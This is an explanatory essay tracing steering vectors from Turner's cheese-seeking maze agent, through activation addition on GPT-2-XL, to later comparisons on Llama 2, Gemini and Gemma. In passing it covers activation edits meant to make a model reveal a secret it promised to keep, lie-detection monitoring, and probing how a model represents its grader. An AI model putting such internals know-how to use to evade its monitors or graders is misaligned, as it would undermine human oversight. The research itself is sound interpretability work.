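Turner's first idea for changing the mouse's behaviour had been simpler, and came before anyone had identified the cheese channels. He ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

v_cheese = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese)

Here A is the list of all 32,768 activations in the layer, with the mouse at its starting square. As the mouse moves through the maze, the researchers replace its current activations A with

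A′ = A + α · v_cheese

where α = −1 subtracts the vector. At the starting square this gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the result there is trivial. Elsewhere the activations are different and nothing guarantees that the same subtraction will work.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector reduced the mouse's median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector did not work simply by disrupting the network.

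Adding the cheese vector, with α = +1, had almost no effect. Turner had first thought the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly. Grietzer suggested that it encodes the presence of cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would add no new information, because the network had already detected the cheese. This is supported by the finding that a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese, though in a few it did not.

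Turner had failed to find other vectors in January 2023, and a colleague questioned whether the method was more than a one-off. Turner decided that he would become much more pessimistic if he couldn't find a second vector within a day. He gave his first idea a 30% chance of working, and it worked. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more likely to go to the top right when an open path reached the extreme corner, so Turner computed

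v_top-right = A(maze with a path to the extreme corner) − A(original maze)

Adding this vector drew the mouse to the top-right corner, even in a maze where the mouse normally stopped well below it. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why. The vector often worked in mazes with a different layout, though vectors from small mazes could send the mouse to odd places in large ones. In one maze, the mouse still behaved reasonably when the vector was multiplied by ten, but its behaviour broke down when the vector was multiplied by twenty.

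When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This surprised them because training had not prepared the network for either change.

Turner also checked whether the cheese vector worked on the other 14 networks that Langosco's team had trained, each with cheese in a different region. He had given an 80% chance that it would clearly work on at least seven. It worked on 13, although one result was ambiguous because that network rarely went towards cheese. The remaining network had always found cheese in the corner square during training and never went out of its way for it, so there was nothing to subtract.

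After seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that the same method could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% in early March, after other vectors had failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later, after seeing more results and reading related work.

### Knowing where the cheese is and wanting it

One reader asked why Turner described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode where the cheese is. The distinction matters for safety because changing an agent's beliefs can change its behavior without changing its goals, as when a thief breaks into a different house after being told that the jewels are next door.

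Turner answered that he used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse towards a target, which normally moves with the cheese. Changing the cheese's apparent location does change the motivation under this definition. The reader replied that editing beliefs would not reliably control a smarter agent with complicated plans. Turner agreed, and said he was more interested in learning how motivations are built.

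Most of the evidence favours the reader's interpretation of channel 55 and the cheese vector. Both are tied to a location, and adding the cheese vector does not make the mouse seek cheese more. Grietzer's best counterargument was that different cheese channels seem to feed different computations that encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. For instance, editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Even if he is right, the channels would be inputs to the mouse's goals, not the goals themselves.

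The top-right vector is a better candidate for a motivation, because it draws the agent more strongly to the corner and works across mazes. Mini and colleagues suggested that it raises the corner's "priority". But the two mazes used to compute it differ in whether a path to the extreme corner is open, so the vector might instead encode that such a path exists.

A later study of the same network examined its last convolutional layer, where many channels correspond to directions. At decision squares where channel 73 was strongly active, the mouse went right about 98% of the time. Going right nearly always led to the cheese when the cheese was in the training region, but when it was elsewhere, going right led to the cheese in only about a third of cases and to the corner in the rest. In another experiment, the researcher put the cheese in the bottom-right corner and set an "up" channel to zero,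 which raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%. Many small influences thus add up to a decision, much as shard theory proposes. But the same channel in this layer can push the mouse towards either target, so the network does not keep a cheese shard and a corner shard fully separate there.

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town tested whether separate channels for separate targets appear in a harder game. The researchers trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, open the matching locks and reach a gem. They found that the same channels were active for all the targets, at different levels, with no channel devoted to any one of them.

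The researchers called the mechanism "spatial gating". Activations were strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero once it had collected the object there. When the researchers set the activations in some regions to zero, the agent avoided those regions every time, even though its path was clear.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In a maze without locks, the unmodified agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 made it choose the green key first 94% of the time, perhaps because higher activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key first 52% of the time, which the researchers could not fully explain. Using the cheese vector method to steer the agent towards or away from particular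 objects worked far less well.

The network's pursuit of the blue key fits shard theory's emphasis on reinforcement history. Without locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it still followed the steps that had led there in training. However, this network had no dedicated channels, so the cheese channels may be specific to a game with one target. Most of the thesis's results also come from a single small network at one point in its training.

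None of these experiments tests the more ambitious parts of shard theory. They examine trained networks without tracking how reinforcement formed the influences inside them. Turner thought convolutional networks like this one were badly suited to search, so the mouse cannot show whether shards bid for plans or bargain with one another. The mouse gives up reward when it passes cheese on its way to an empty corner, which agrees with Turner's view that reward need not become a learner's goal. But this is weak evidence about more capable systems. The network has no memory and never receives its reward as an input, so it had little chance to learn to pursue reward itself.

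A reader also predicted that a stronger learning algorithm, or cheese scattered throughout the maze in training, would produce a mouse that nearly always found the cheese. Turner replied that even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 block sometimes went to the corner. He accepted that scattering the cheese more widely might produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker. If it did, the mouse's mixture of goals would be largely a result of its narrow training, and weak evidence of what an agent learns from more varied experience.

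## Activation addition: steering GPT-2-XL with a vector

After the cheese vector changed the mouse's route without retraining, Turner wanted to know whether the same subtraction would work on a language model. Shard theory gave him a reason to expect it would, because a network's activations reflect its current situation, so editing them might change which shards are active.

In May 2023 he and four collaborators published their first results on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had first called the method "algebraic value editing", but renamed it activation addition, or ActAdd, because using the old name meant assuming that they were editing values. They also coined "activation engineering" for the family of techniques that change a model's behaviour by modifying its activations.

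### Adding one prompt to another

GPT-2-XL splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a list of 1,600 numbers called the residual stream, which initially encodes the token. Each of the model's 48 layers reads the lists, computes something from them and adds the result back, so the residual stream is a running total that later layers can use. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

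Activation addition has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before that layer.
3. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position. The result is the steering vector.
4. Multiply the vector by a coefficient, which sets the strength of the effect.
5. Run the model on a new prompt, add the multiplied vector to the residual stream just before the same layer, and let the remaining layers finish as usual.

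As a formula,

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where h is the new prompt's activations, h₊ and h₋ are the activations of the two contrasting prompts, and c is the coefficient. For an invented example with two numbers instead of 1,600, let h₊ = (3, 1), h₋ = (1, 4) and c = 5. The difference is (2, −3), and five times that is (10, −15). Adding this to h = (20, 20) gives h′ = (30, 5).

The two prompts must have the same number of tokens. GPT-2 splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate" but keeps "Love" whole, so the team padded "Love" with a space. They normally added the vector to the first few tokens of the new prompt. Adding it to the last few made the output mention the intended topic slightly more often but also made it ungrammatical, perhaps because the model had no later tokens in which to recover.

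The team reported that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" worked badly, but the evidence for this is weak. In a blind comparison, one reader judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the paired version more loving 12 times. Turner replied that the preference for pairs came from early testing and that he had no experiment to cite.

### Successes and failures

The best-known example adds the "Love" − "Hate" vector before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. GPT-2-XL normally continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

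The team said they picked this example from 30 completions because they wanted a striking change without profanity. For their other demonstrations, they showed the best of three completions. They dropped one of twelve planned demonstrations because its first three completions were unimpressive.

The team made another vector by subtracting the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". They added it before layer 24 with a coefficient of 10 and had the model complete a sentence about where people flock to see the tower. None of the three completions sent people to Paris, but only the featured one, which sent them to the Vatican, put the tower in Rome. The other two sent them to Florence and to the French Quarter of New Orleans. Slightly different wordings of the two prompts worked much less well, and the team did not know why.

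The team tried for about an hour to find a vector that made GPT-2-XL write in French, without success. When they subtracted "My name is" from "Je m'appelle", the model's output included the claim that "the 'appelle' is a mare". A reader later produced French-looking text from the smallest GPT-2 by adding 56 vectors at once, built from sentences that switch from English to French. The text made little sense, but the model's continuation of an ordinary French prompt made little sense either, so part of the problem was that GPT-2 could barely write French.

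The team could make GPT-2-XL mention a subject but failed to give it a conditional instruction. When they tried to make it follow the word "goose" with a special phrase, it produced gibberish.

### Measuring the effect

Hand-picked completions cannot show how often a method works or what damage it does. The team therefore measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

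Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token given the preceding tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20.

In the first test, GPT-4 wrote essays about the wedding and shipping industries, and the team measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without a "weddings" vector. Adding the vector at layers 10 to 17 lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences without raising it on the shipping sentences. Adding it before layer 9 raised perplexity on the shipping sentences. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to harm the model, and the team acknowledged that some of their demonstrations had probably harmed it too, because they used larger coefficients.

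In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) extended the test to 300,000 web documents, half of which contained wedding words. The vector lowered perplexity more as wedding words became more frequent, by up to about 4%. They also generated 200 completions of "I went up to my friend and said" for each layer. At layer 6, which worked best, over 90% of completions contained a wedding word, compared with about 2% without the vector.

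To look for side effects, Turner and colleagues gave the model nearly 30,000 general-knowledge sentences to complete, such as one about what a salad spinner removes. The wedding vector made almost no difference. But even without steering, GPT-2-XL's first choice was right only about 10% of the time, so its accuracy had little room to fall. They did not test the effect on reasoning.

Random vectors served as a control for the size of the "Anger" − "Calm" vector, which at a coefficient of 10 is nearly ten times as large as the activations it is added to. A random vector as large as "Anger" − "Calm" at a coefficient of 1 barely changed the completions, and one ten times larger changed them noticeably but left them coherent. Across dozens of prompts, the anger vector also changed the next-token probabilities less than a random vector did. GPT-2-XL therefore tolerates a lot of noise, and the anger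 vector's effect comes from its direction, not just its size.

The team tested in two ways whether the method does more than add extra words to the prompt. First, they took the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" before any layer had processed the words and added it at layer 20. The completions were no angrier than usual, so most of the effect must come from the processing in the earlier layers. Second, they compared the "weddings" vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence.

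| Change in the model's input or activations | Perplexity ratio, wedding sentences | Perplexity ratio, other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| "weddings" vector added at layer 16 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| "weddings" placed before the text | 0.890 | 1.132 |

A ratio below 1 means the change improved the model's predictions. The extra word and the vector both helped on wedding sentences, but the word made other text harder to predict and the vector did not. This is good evidence that the two work differently, but it does not show that steering is better than prompting, because, as the team said, nobody trying to write a good prompt would simply insert "weddings".

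### Later versions of the paper

The first version of the paper added the web-document and general-knowledge tests to the original post. A later version, retitled *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, also tested the "Love" − "Hate" vector's effect on sentiment and toxicity in two newer models, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and LLaMA-3 with 8 billion. Toxicity fell by 17% on OPT and 5% on LLaMA-3.

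In the sentiment test, the models continued film reviews, and a classifier judged whether each continuation had the opposite sentiment to the review. Disfluency is the perplexity that another language model assigns to the continuation, so lower is better.

| Model and method | Negative to positive | Disfluency | Positive to negative | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 44.5% | 9.4 | 17.5% | 9.0 |
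| OPT, prompting | 36.5% | 50.9 | 30.7% | 53.5 |
| OPT, ActAdd | 56.4% | 21.0 | 43.2% | 24.2 |
| OPT, PREADD | 62.4% | 67.1 | 63.1% | 68.4 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 41.7% | 6.1 | 13.8% | 5.8 |
| LLaMA-3, ActAdd | 66.9% | 15.2 | 26.8% | 8.6 |

Turner and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results, but these figures support a weaker conclusion. PREADD, which adjusts the model's next-token predictions directly, changed the sentiment more often than ActAdd on the same model, though its text was much less fluent. ActAdd's 66.9% is the highest success rate in the table, but it comes from a newer model than PREADD's. The paper also reports a 21-point gain in positive continuations on OPT, whereas its table shows a 12-point gain. Comparisons between methods are rough because the team took some of the other methods' figures from the PREADD paper, which used different sampling settings and a different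 model to score fluency.

The team repeated five of the demonstrations on Llama-13B, and three failed: those for anger, the Eiffel Tower and avoiding talk of injuries.

None of these tests measures a model's goals. Turner and colleagues speculated that ActAdd changes the mixture of goals active in the model, but a vector that only made loving words more likely would produce the same sentiment scores. In 2023, Turner described a pessimistic case in which the method would make "superficial stylistic edits" and an optimistic case in which it would switch a model's priorities on and off. He also described a test that could help distinguish them, in which a model promises to keep a secret and a vector makes it reveal the secret in many different situations. He gave a 65% chance that a competent team could do this within eight months.

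### Who invented steering vectors

The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They worked with the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). For each target sentence, they added a random vector to the model's activations, then adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model produced the sentence, keeping the model's weights fixed. They could recover almost any sentence this way when they added the vector in the middle layers.

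They had also used subtraction, taking the difference between the average vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews. Adding twice this difference to the vector for "the taste is excellent!" gave "the taste is unpleasant." A researcher had already used subtraction in image generation in 2016, making faces smile by adding the difference between the average vectors for smiling and unsmiling faces.

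Turner's team cited this history, but some readers thought the post overstated how new the method was. One researcher argued in the comments that the method applied well-explored ideas to a new use, and that averaging activations is much like one step of gradient descent. Turner answered that his team was the first to steer a language model this way without optimization, which let them try a new vector in minutes.

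ActAdd takes its vector from the model's ordinary processing of two prompts. This is faster than finding a vector by optimization, which can also produce one unlike anything the model normally computes. When ActAdd's vector works on a third prompt, this suggests that the model represents the contrast between the first two as roughly the same direction in different contexts and uses it to choose words. The team cautioned, however, that GPT-2-XL need not have a single "wedding" direction just because a vector makes it talk about weddings.

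Two other groups developed related methods in 2023. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for truthfulness in attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They trained a simple classifier on each head to separate true answers from false ones, selected the heads where it worked best, and shifted those heads' activations in the truthful direction at every token. This raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Stronger shifts made the answers less helpful. Li and colleagues cited Turner's post as earlier work, while Turner's team said the two methods were developed independently. Inference-time intervention needs labelled answers, unlike ActAdd, but it was tested on a standard benchmark instead of selected examples.

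Zou, Phan and colleagues also credited ActAdd in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They had a broader aim, using directions in activation space both to control a model and to monitor it, for instance to detect lying. Their methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

### From Llama 2 to Gemini

A single pair of prompts differs in accidental ways as well as the intended one. Contrastive activation addition, which Nina Panickssery developed with Turner and others in 2023, reduces this problem by averaging over many pairs. Each pair repeats the same question with two different answers, only one of which shows the desired behaviour. On Llama 2, the averaged vectors changed traits such as how often the model hallucinated. But they raised the TruthfulQA score of a version of that model by only about 3 points, compared with about 15 for BiDPO, a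 later method that optimizes the vector.

At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried BiDPO on Gemini 1.5. They trained a vector on 256 TruthfulQA questions so that adding it made the correct answer more likely and subtracting it made that answer less likely. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, adding the vector raised the score on new questions by 16 points. Putting the same 256 examples in the prompt raised it by only 4. LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, raised it by 17.8 but trained far more parameters.

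On an updated version of Gemini 1.5, however, prompting beat steering. The vector worked about as well as before, raising the score from 75% to 92.6%, but the newer model learned much more from its prompt. The 256 examples now produced 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. A team inside Google that had strongly preferred the steered model to a prompted one also switched its preference.

The researchers also found problems with some of their earlier successes. The vector had seemed to help the model recognize invented answers in another benchmark, but their copy of the data had the correct and incorrect labels reversed. They concluded that TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions were low quality, so the vector might have helped Gemini spot patterns in the answers instead of making it more truthful. Kurzeja and Turner called the result "largely negative" and ended the project.

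### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting also steered models better than every other existing method in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison on Google's open Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into many features that researchers can strengthen or weaken, were not competitive.

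Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs*, partly rebutted the last result. When they used labelled data to choose and name the sparse autoencoders' features, the autoencoders came close to AxBench's score for LoRA. Much of the earlier weakness may have come from choosing the wrong features. But the improvement depends on labelled data, so it loses part of the appeal of ActAdd, which needs only two prompts from the user.

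Reliability is a more basic problem, because an average improvement can hide many cases where a vector backfires. An evaluation of contrastive activation addition found that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs for every behaviour it covered, and sometimes had the wrong sign. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but they often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual samples, and none was clearly best. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found that results varied substantially between models.

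Braun (2026) investigated why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. Steering vectors are more reliable when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions. If they point in many directions, no single vector can represent the behaviour well. The original ActAdd procedure uses only one pair of prompts, so the user has no other differences to compare and cannot tell in advance whether the vector will generalize.

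These comparisons involve much smaller or older models than the best ones of late 2026, and they mostly evaluate steering as a way to improve output. Steering can also be used to test which internal representations affect a model's behaviour, as in Anthropic's experiment on how Claude Fable 5 represents its grader. A prompt cannot easily replace this kind of test, because mentioning the grader would give the model new information about it.
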